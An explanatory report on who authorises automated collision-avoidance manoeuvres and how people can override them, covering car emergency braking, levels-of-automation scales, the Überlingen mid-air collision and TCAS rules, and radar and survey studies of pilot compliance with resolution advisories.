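# Who may authorise an automated manoeuvre, and when people can override it: autonomous vehicles and spacecraft fleets

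## What authority and override mean when a machine can steer

Collision avoidance means noticing that two moving objects are about to hit each other and moving at least one of them. For most of the history of transport, people did both, but software now does some or all of the work. An airliner's collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend (a resolution advisory), many cars brake before their drivers do, and satellite operators use computers to estimate the probability of a collision and plan a small change of course. In each case, somebody has to decide beforehand what the software may do alone and how a person may intervene.

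A driver on a city street sees the van ahead stop dead, checks the next lane and is about to swing round it. Her car's emergency braking system detects the same van and brakes hard, taking away the speed she needs to get past. Regulation 152 of the UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle standards, covers this kind of braking in passenger cars and light vans. It lets her take control at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pushing the accelerator to the floor. *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard based on the same regulation, repeats the provision. The word "conscious" is hard to apply because sensors register pedal travel and steering angle, and a driver who stamps on the wrong pedal in fright can produce much the same signal as one who presses it deliberately.

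Authority, in this sense, is the permission that somebody grants in advance to start, change or stop a manoeuvre. An override is a human action that stops, replaces or blocks what the automation is doing. Four questions bring out how any such system divides the work:

- Who authorises the manoeuvre?
- How long does a person have to respond?
- How does the override work?
- Who is responsible for the result?

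For the braking car, the first three questions have short answers. Regulators and the manufacturer authorised the braking before the driver bought the car, she has a moment at most to override it, and she does so with the wheel or the pedal. Responsibility is harder to assign. If she overrides and hits a cyclist in the next lane, she used her authority badly. If she lets the car brake and a lorry runs into the back of it, she had the authority to prevent that too, at least formally.

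### Advice, veto and report

Software and people can share a manoeuvre in three basic ways. The software can issue an instruction (an advisory) for a person to carry out, announce a manoeuvre and perform it unless somebody vetoes it, or act and report afterwards. In practice, these differ in what happens when a person does nothing. An advisory is not carried out, an announced manoeuvre goes ahead because silence counts as consent, and in the third case the software acts whether or not anyone responds. Real systems often combine these arrangements within a few seconds. For example, a car with automatic braking can warn its driver, brake if she does not respond, and still let her override it while it brakes.

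The distinctions come from a longer scale, the ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, but it became famous for this scale. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts without involving anyone. The levels in between include a computer that suggests an action, one that acts once a person approves, one that allows a limited time for a veto, and one that acts and then informs the person.

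A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system might automate the first three almost completely and leave the last to a person. Someone told only that this system was "60 per cent autonomous" would not know who moves the controls. Sheridan himself remarked with some concern that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than he expected.

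*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) offers a six-level scale, intended partly for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public. At level 2, the onboard software forecasts risks and devises responses, but staff on the ground must start every action. At level 3, the software may act on faults and risks without approval, but staff must still approve plans for the mission as a whole. At level 4, it also carries out mission plans without approval and reports what it did. Level 3 is of particular interest for collision avoidance because it divides authority by the kind of action, so a satellite may need permission to change its mission but not to protect itself. The scale has no level at which the software acts unless a person vetoes the action. The omission may or may not be deliberate, but it suits spacecraft because a satellite out of contact cannot receive a veto,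 and Baker and Phillips list communication delays and gaps among the reasons for automating spacecraft.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare automatic braking with a warning when a driver fails to brake. The software has probability *p* of recognising a dangerous situation and probability *q* of correctly detecting that the driver has not braked. If the two functions fail independently, automatic braking prevents the crash with probability *pq*. A warning prevents it with probability *pqr*, where *r* is the chance that the driver heeds the warning. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking is at least as likely as a warning to prevent the crash. With invented values of *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.7, automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent of these crashes and a warning about 65 per cent.

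So the case for advice has to rest on false alarms. Both versions mistake a safe road for a dangerous one equally often, but a mistaken warning irritates the driver, whereas mistaken braking may get her hit from behind. Designers could let the software collect more data before it acts. That would make automatic braking more trustworthy, but it would make warnings less useful because drivers would have less time to respond.

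Inagaki and Sheridan also consider the reverse situation, where the software would have to stop a driver who has begun to change lanes in front of a faster car. "Hard" protection temporarily ignores the steering input. "Soft" protection stiffens the wheel, but the driver can override it by pushing harder. By the same calculation as before, hard protection prevents more crashes. But in earlier driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, people readily accepted automatic braking and did not fully accept hard protection. The simulated software made no errors, so false alarms cannot explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are much less willing to let it stop them from doing what they want. They propose soft protection as a compromise, although it allows some crashes that hard protection would have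 prevented.

### The time budget

An override is only useful if a person can complete it before the outcome is fixed. Written as an inequality:

*t*(detection) + *t*(transmission) + *t*(understanding) + *t*(decision) + *t*(execution) < *T*

*T* is the time from when the hazard first becomes detectable to the last moment at which a manoeuvre still works. Subtracting detection time from *T* leaves the time budget, which has to cover every other step. Execution includes the vehicle's delay in responding as well as the movement of a person's hand.

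The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), an advisory circular from the American aviation regulator, gives figures for these terms, based on US naval data, for a pilot who spots another aircraft through the windscreen. The pilot takes 0.1 seconds to see the object, 1.0 to recognise it as an aircraft, 5.0 to realise it is on a collision course and 4.0 to decide whether to turn left or right. The pilot's muscles then take 0.4 seconds to react and the aircraft takes 2.0 to respond, for a total of 12.5 seconds. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 150 knots each would close about one nautical mile in that time. Transmission adds no delay because the pilot is on board, but a pilot who has been looking at the instruments needs another one or two seconds to refocus.

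Understanding and deciding take nine of the 12.5 seconds, and faster sensors and controls barely reduce that time. An advisory can remove much of the decision, since the pilot no longer has to choose a direction. A veto removes neither step, because a person must understand the situation before judging the machine's choice.

In an invented case, a supervisor on the ground monitors an uncrewed cargo aircraft. The operating manual allows the supervisor to veto any avoidance manoeuvre. Radio signals take one second to travel in each direction. The aircraft's sensors detect a small plane 12 seconds before the last moment at which a turn would still avoid a collision.

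| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The software selects a right turn |
| 2 | The proposed turn appears on the supervisor's screen |
| 9 | Last moment to send a veto that arrives before the turn command |
| 10 | The software commands the turn |
| 12 | The aircraft starts to turn, just in time |
| 12.5 | The supervisor, at the FAA's pace, presses the veto |

The supervisor has seven seconds to veto the turn but needs 10.5, the FAA's total without the aircraft's lag. The veto would therefore reach the aircraft 3.5 seconds after the turn command, and stopping the turn then would only put the aircraft back on its collision course with no time for another attempt. The FAA's figures describe someone looking through glass, and a good display would help, but even halving the five seconds spent recognising the collision course would leave the supervisor a second short. The supervisor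 could press the button by reflex well within the seven seconds, but without judging the turn, and would be just as likely to block a good turn as a bad one.

Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto doesn't help either, because the supervisor would still respond too late and the aircraft would fly straight on while it waited. People can use their authority earlier, for instance by ruling out turns towards a certain hillside before take-off. They then have hours to decide about a class of manoeuvres, and the software applies the decision in seconds.

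### The person kept for emergencies

The seconds in the inequality also depend on what the person was doing before the alarm. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about this in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mostly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which typically means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

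Both jobs go badly, for connected reasons. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. They overcorrect, then have to work out whether odd readings come from the fault or from their last correction. Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades, and learning its present state takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over when an alarm sounds has not had that time. Yet takeovers usually happen because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

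Watching does not keep the operator ready either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking a person to check the software's choices raises a deeper problem. If the software has the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then verifying its choices as they happen is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

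Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, many of them from industrial control rooms, and does not measure how much worse an out-of-practice operator performs. She also notes that regular manual control and realistic simulators preserve skill, and that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. Her argument therefore applies most where interventions are rare, and less to, say, the remote assistance staff who answer questions from driverless cars all day. The most reliable automation may thus need the most expensive training. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response rather than training. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

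### Authority beforehand, responsibility afterwards

Authority concerns what someone may do, and people settle it before the event. Responsibility includes a duty to see that things go well, but it matters most afterwards, when a court, an employer or an investigator asks who must answer for the result. Authority and responsibility do not always go together. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

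The cargo aircraft shows how authority and responsibility can separate. Suppose the software turns the aircraft into a second plane that the sensors missed. An investigator finds that the supervisor had the right to veto the turn, saw it proposed on the screen, and let it proceed. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against treating this as consent. They write that where the time was too short for a human decision, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely because the operator held every authority. Software can also have authority without responsibility. Its designers may permit it to turn an aircraft without asking, but nobody can fine it or put it on trial, so responsibility has to fall on a person or organisation that was not at the controls.

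*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) restates a human factors principle that capability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use. The law does not always follow this principle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, in the version Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances and always be able to perform every manoeuvre required. Read strictly, that would rule out automatic emergency braking, which exists because drivers sometimes cannot meet that requirement.

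Holding the person on duty responsible anyway gives that person a reason to stay alert, and gives anyone injured in a crash someone to hold accountable. The threat of blame does little when there is too little time to act, because it will not make a supervisor who needs 10.5 seconds respond in seven. The need for someone accountable is a good reason to name a person in advance. In the invented flight, the better candidates are the people who chose the sensors and the radio link, knew that these left a seven-second window, and still wrote in the manual that the supervisor could veto the turn.

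## The Überlingen collision and the rule that pilots follow the machine

In 2002, an airline crew could receive one order from an air traffic controller and the opposite one from the aircraft's own collision avoidance system. The crew had about half a minute to decide which to follow. Their manuals left them that choice, and international rules did not clearly establish which order took priority. On 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen, a crew in that position followed the controller, while the crew of the other aircraft followed their collision avoidance system. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

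### How two aircraft agree on a direction

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers and ground radar. The airliner version, TCAS II, sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same units that answer ground radar, and they reply. TCAS II works out the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and its bearing from a directional antenna. The reply normally includes the aircraft's altitude. After several replies, the computer can calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing.

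It then estimates the time left until their closest approach, which engineers call tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

A second calculation divides the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. TCAS normally issues an alert when both times fall below a threshold. Fixed minimum distances cover aircraft that drift together so slowly that tau stays long even when they are close. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 of TCAS II gives these thresholds:

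| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Longer thresholds would give crews more time but also more unnecessary alerts. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS issues no resolution advisories at all.

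The traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic" with a symbol on the display. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory (RA), but they should not manoeuvre because of it. An RA is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and it never includes a turn.

The computer chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both forward to the closest approach. The calculation assumes that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds, accelerate at a quarter of gravity, and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The computer picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction also gives enough separation. If the first advisory is not enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute, with only 2.5 seconds for the pilot to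 respond.

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers also have to choose opposite directions. Usually one computer identifies the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. If it selects a climb, it sends a message every second restricting the other aircraft to downward advisories. If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. These messages carry the computers' selections but not the pilots' responses, which show up only later as changes in altitude.

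### The last minute

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of one TCAS computer. A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, on paths that crossed at nearly a right angle, and Zurich air traffic control was handling both.

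One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the visual conflict alert was unavailable. The controller was also busy with a late Airbus approaching another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

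| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the control column forward; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 34 | | The pilot has switched off the autopilot and is starting down |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
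| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and the instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent and the pilot complies |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb; the copilot points it out again | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The equipment worked as designed. When the computers issued their resolution advisories, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at roughly 710 knots, which gives a tau of 36 seconds, and they collided 36 seconds later. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its computer issued a descend advisory and the Tupolev's issued a climb advisory.

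### Two crews with reasons

The Boeing's pilots did what their training required. The captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the advisory and reached the advised rate of descent in twelve. He could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, but his own advisory began during the last second of that transmission, and the copilot was away from his seat without a headset. The crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory. The BFU considered that generally too long, but found that they had called at the first opportunity, because the controller and the Tupolev had been using the frequency.

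The case for the Tupolev's crew is weaker but still reasonable. They had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and knew it was at their altitude. A controller with radar then gave them an urgent order that fitted what they could see, and they had already begun to obey when the climb advisory sounded. Their operations manual described looking out and following controllers as the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a climb advisory under "recommendation to the crew".

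The manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. So the instructor, who was in command, could have read it as making the climb optional, but not as allowing him to descend. None of the pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU thought the instructor may not have known that the system would normally send the other aircraft the opposite way. The copilot, who twice drew attention to the advisory, had no official duties on that flight and did not press the point.

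Russia's published procedure for aircraft meeting at the same altitude would also have had the Tupolev descend. Under that procedure, a captain who saw the other aircraft on the left descended and one who saw it on the right climbed, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. German rules applied at Überlingen, and nothing shows that the crew had the Russian procedure in mind, but a pilot trained under it is unlikely to have found a descent strange.

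### What the rules left open

The investigators named the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes. They listed the regulations on TCAS among the systemic causes, finding them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had clearly warned that manoeuvring against an advisory could reduce separation and "must be avoided", but the warning was in an annex full of technical specifications. The operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to consult, described TCAS as assistance and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority". They did not say what to do when a controller and an advisory disagreed. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories, but it also called TCAS a "backup" to air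 traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. A European leaflet did give priority to the advisory in such a conflict, but it had no legal force for either airline.

A near miss in Japan had already shown the danger of one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend, when he meant to instruct the airline's DC-10. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain continued to descend, the DC-10's crew followed their advisory, and the two aircraft converged until the pilots, who could see each other's aircraft in daylight, swerved to avoid a collision. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747. Japan's investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, but they published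 their report in July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen.

Since ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aeroplane. They must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence. The procedures still include the clause about the captain's judgement and authority, so some of the old tension remains.

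In the United States, FAA guidance also lets a crew decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can assure separation. A crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation", but still may not manoeuvre against the advisory. ICAO's text has no such exception and warns that the aircraft a crew sees may not be the one that caused the advisory. The Überlingen collision supports ICAO's stricter rule. The Tupolev's commander reported seeing the Boeing 56 seconds before the collision, but at night and at that altitude neither crew could judge height or closing speed by eye until the last few seconds.

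### When the controller stops being responsible

A controller normally has to keep aircraft a set distance apart. Under the ICAO procedure already in force in 2002, that duty lapses once an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory. It lapses for that aircraft and for any others that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller takes it up again in one of two ways:

- The crew report that they are back on their clearance, and the controller acknowledges the report.
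- The crew report that they are returning to it, and the controller acknowledges this and issues a different clearance, which the crew acknowledge in turn.

ICAO has kept both conditions. The American version also relieves the controller of responsibility for separation from terrain and obstacles. The controller's responsibilities resume when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or when the crew report the manoeuvre complete or have carried out a new clearance. In the last two cases, the controller must also observe that standard separation exists.

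A separate ICAO provision forbids the controller to alter an aircraft's path after its pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. The controller's responsibility for separation therefore lapses when the manoeuvre begins, but the prohibition applies only once the pilot reports it. At Überlingen the report came about 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began, and in that time the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. He could not have known that the Boeing was descending, because his radar did not show it until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS can transmit its advisories to ground stations automatically, but nobody had activated that link in 2002.

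### Why a sensible override can cause the collision

At least three plans could have kept the aircraft apart that night. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing descended. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. Under the Russian rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing climbed. The Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided.

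Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they met. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it, and the instructor's decision would have looked like good airmanship. The Boeing would have passed beneath the Tupolev by the same margin if the Tupolev had ignored both orders and stayed level.

A pilot who overrides an advisory therefore has to know where the other aircraft is and predict what its crew will do. The best prediction is that they will follow an advisory opposite to his own, so if he flies against his, he heads towards where TCAS has just sent them. Staying level gives up some of the planned separation, but a contrary manoeuvre can remove all of it. This is why both ICAO and the FAA allow some exceptions to following an advisory but none to the ban on flying against it.

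The need for a common rule doesn't by itself explain why crews should follow TCAS. Always obeying the controller would also coordinate two crews, and a controller can see traffic throughout the sector. But a resolution advisory normally appears when the controller's separation has already failed. TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while the Zurich controller's picture of the Boeing was twelve seconds old just before its last refresh. A controller also has to speak to two crews in turn on a shared frequency, whereas the TCAS computers exchange their choices without using it. The BFU concluded that a pilot should keep the final power of decision in principle but has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

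Advisories are not always right. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS leaves fewer than a tenth of the near mid-air collisions that would otherwise occur, and that it causes some new ones. An override might save lives in one of those cases, but the pilots would have to recognise it within half a minute and be sure that the other crew would not respond in a way that cancels the correction.

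Engineers have since made the system better at handling pilots who disobey it. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The designers had restricted reversals so that frequent changes would not make pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen the aircraft descended almost together and never met the condition. Version 7.1, released in 2008, can recognise when two aircraft are climbing or descending together and reverse the advisories sooner. But it can make only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter, so a crew that changes its mind afterwards could still defeat it.

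### What the rule takes for granted

The priority rule works best when both aircraft carry compatible equipment. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, the system can advise only its own crew, and the other pilot may move the wrong way without knowing it. The United States required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1993, and Europe introduced a similar requirement from 2000. At the time of the accident, the rules still let an airline fly an aircraft for up to ten days with its TCAS out of order.

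The computers also need a single standard for their messages. The American TCAS and ICAO's own design were incompatible until version 7. Crews need a common standard just as much. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the Tupolev's airline had fitted it only to aircraft bound for regions that did, including Europe. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made twelve flights abroad with the system and the instructor four, but neither had ever had to follow a real resolution advisory.

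Finally, the projections assume that the pilot responds within five seconds and at the right rate. But the FAA records that pilots ignored most of the early advisories to reverse a climb or descent already under way, so the designers of version 7.0 made those advisories rarer.

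## How often pilots obey collision advisories, and letting the autopilot fly them

Since Überlingen, international rules have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for air navigation safety in Europe, has used radar to check whether they do. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of recordings from the crowded airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They compared the TCAS advisories, which aircraft now report to ground stations, with how the aircraft then moved.

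Few pilots get much practice responding to collision advisories. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), using slightly different counts from the first edition of the study, puts the rate at one advisory per 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

Michalski and Drozdowski excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, since the crew might not have had time to respond. That left 1,176 initial advisories. In 144 of these, TCAS only told the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the radar messages did not include the limits. For the other 1,032, the analysts checked whether the aircraft reached the vertical speed expected in guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association.

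Eight seconds after the advisory, 391 aircraft (37.9 per cent) were following it correctly. Another 24 per cent had responded too weakly and 4 per cent too strongly. The remaining 34 per cent were moving in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, repeated the 38 and 34 per cent figures and called the trend alarming.

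### Why a third seemed to fly the wrong way

A third of crews gave "opposite" responses, but most of these were much less dangerous than the Tupolev's mistake. Of the 348 "opposite" responses, 315 were to advisories to level off, a type that made up nearly two-thirds of all the advisories in the study. Typically, an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude while another flies 1,000 feet above that altitude. The controller has spaced them correctly and the first aircraft is about to level off anyway, but TCAS projects its present climb and predicts a collision.

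Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot who behaves exactly as TCAS assumes takes five seconds to react and then slows the climb at a quarter of gravity. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, and it levels off just after nine seconds. A test at eight seconds does not allow for this. It has a similar problem when an aircraft in level flight receives a descend advisory, because the pilot takes five seconds to react and the aircraft then takes 3.1 seconds to accelerate, for a total of 8.1 seconds.

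After experts raised this objection, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second test. It accounts for the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began, the five-second reaction time and the expected acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed changed in the wrong direction after the advisory.

| Response | Fixed test, 8 seconds | Fixed test, 12 seconds | Adjusted test, 8 seconds | Adjusted test, 12 seconds |
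|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No detectable response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

Almost no opposite responses remain. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote in 2020 that crews in these level-off cases increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The later report describes most of these responses as late rather than opposite. In one example, the crew complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory and still passed 952 feet from the other aircraft.

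Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the fixed test counts too many opposite responses, but they want data recorded on board aircraft before they choose between it and the adjusted test. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, an online calculator for evaluating responses after a flight, already uses only the adjusted test. The adjusted figures seem the better guide to what crews did, but even by that test, crews flew 45 per cent of advisories incorrectly.

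### Climbs, descents and near misses

Crews responded much worse to TCAS advisories to climb or descend than to advisories to level off. On either test, they flew at most about a third of the climb and descend advisories correctly, and more time did not help. Of the 42 climb advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, crews had followed only six within 16 seconds. Crews in level flight were especially unresponsive, with no clear reaction on radar after eight seconds in 24 of 38 cases.

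Crews also struggled when TCAS changed its advice. Of 29 second advisories that called for a climb or descent, they flew 18 too weakly or in the wrong direction. The sample is small, but such errors are particularly dangerous because TCAS strengthens or reverses an advisory when the first one isn't working.

To see whether compliance affected safety, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They used only cases with a single advisory:

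| Response (fixed test) | Climb advisories: average vertical gap | Descend advisories: average vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 643 feet (1 case) | 407 feet (4 cases) |
| Too weak | 331 feet (11 cases) | 295 feet (12 cases) |
| Opposite | 268 feet (8 cases) | 60 feet (2 cases) |

In one of the weak responses to a climb advisory, the vertical gap was 24 feet. The averages fall in the expected order, but one column has only one correct response, which is too few to show how much compliance helped. The other aircraft may also have manoeuvred, and nobody knows how far apart the two would have passed without TCAS. The study could not explain why crews responded as they did, because radar does not record what they could see or what a controller had just told them.

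Some crews could not have received an advisory to climb or descend during part of their flight. Among 122,068 airline flights over two weeks, 696 had TCAS set to give only traffic advisories for at least five minutes. Most of those crews had probably selected the wrong mode. Another 1,715 flights reported no working TCAS for more than five minutes. Together these were about 2 per cent of flights.

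### What pilots say they did

Pilots themselves say they disobey advisories much less often. In a survey of 3,800 pilots at the end of 2016, 37 per cent had received an advisory in the previous five years, and 15 per cent of those pilots had not followed one. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimated from the survey that crews fail to follow about 11 per cent of advisories.

The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. The next most common reasons were that the advisory ended quickly (15 per cent) and that the aircraft was close to the ground (11 per cent). Distrust of TCAS was the reason in only 5 per cent of cases. In more than 70 per cent of the cases without a valid reason, the pilot relied on seeing what appeared to be the other aircraft, although ICAO warns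 that it may be the wrong one.

The gap between 11 and 45 per cent comes largely from what each method counts. A pilot who begins to climb after seven seconds and reaches 900 feet per minute will probably remember following the advisory, but the radar analysis counts this as a weak response. The survey also relied on volunteers' memories of events up to five years old, and on their willingness to admit breaking a rule. The adjusted radar figure at eight seconds is about 10 per cent if it includes only crews who made no detectable response or went the wrong way. This is close to the survey's estimate, but partly by coincidence, because the survey's figure also includes some weak and excessive responses that pilots reported as not following.

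Almost half of the surveyed pilots who had not followed an advisory, or had not followed it precisely, were below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see. But radar data also showed poor responses to climb and descend advisories at cruising altitudes. Seeing the other aircraft may therefore explain many deliberate refusals, but perhaps not most of the slow or weak manoeuvres.

The measured response rate depends heavily on what counts as a response. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examines 80,955 encounters near large US airports in which TCAS first advised a climb or a descent. It counts a crew as having responded if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory required 1,500. By that lenient standard, 56 per cent of crews responded.

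Compliance fell to 29 per cent when the advisory would have reversed a climb or descent already under way, and to 7 per cent when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. In nearly all of the parallel-runway cases, obeying would have meant climbing and abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the crew could see on the neighbouring approach. Some of this non-compliance was probably legitimate under the American exception for traffic in sight, but a single compliance rate counts it together with real errors.

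### Handing the advisory to the autopilot

For years, pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and fly every advisory by hand, watching an indicator they seldom used for such precise work. They often overreacted, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. Airbus responded by connecting TCAS to the autopilot and to the flight director, which displays steering guidance. If the autopilot is on when an advisory begins, it flies the climb or descent. The crew monitor the manoeuvre and report to the controller, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). If the autopilot is off, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by following the flight director.

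A pilot overrides the automatic manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot, normally with a button on the sidestick, and flying by hand. If the crew does nothing while this function is on, the aircraft makes the climb or descent that TCAS selected, whereas an older aircraft would stay on its collision course.

An autopilot should prevent most of the errors found in the radar study. In the adjusted test at eight seconds, crews flew 402 of 894 advisories incorrectly, and 316 of those responses were too weak or too strong. In the other 86 cases, crews made no detectable response or went the wrong way. Some of them may have been slow or confused, but others may have decided against following the advisory, and those crews could just as easily disconnect an autopilot.

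*Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, a reference article revised in 2022, lists the function on every A350 and A380, on A330s built since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of the A330s in service and 31 per cent of the A320 family had it. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing crews, but they grouped aircraft by type and did not separate those that had the function, so we can learn little about it from their result.

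Letting the autopilot fly collision advisories has broad support. Blajev and Drozdowski identified it as the only barrier that limits the consequences when pilots do not follow an advisory correctly. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a proposal from Europe's air traffic research programme, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, would extend automatic responses to all aircraft with TCAS. IFATCA advises crews whose aircraft have the function to keep the autopilot connected and watch it closely.

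### When pilots take back control

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had airline pilots fly simulated arrivals in busy traffic at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs.

Pritchett and Fleming tried three remedies. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective. Automatic execution increased the number of runs with full compliance, but compliance became much worse in crossing climbs, where the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. A pilot who can see traffic above may find such an advisory hard to accept.

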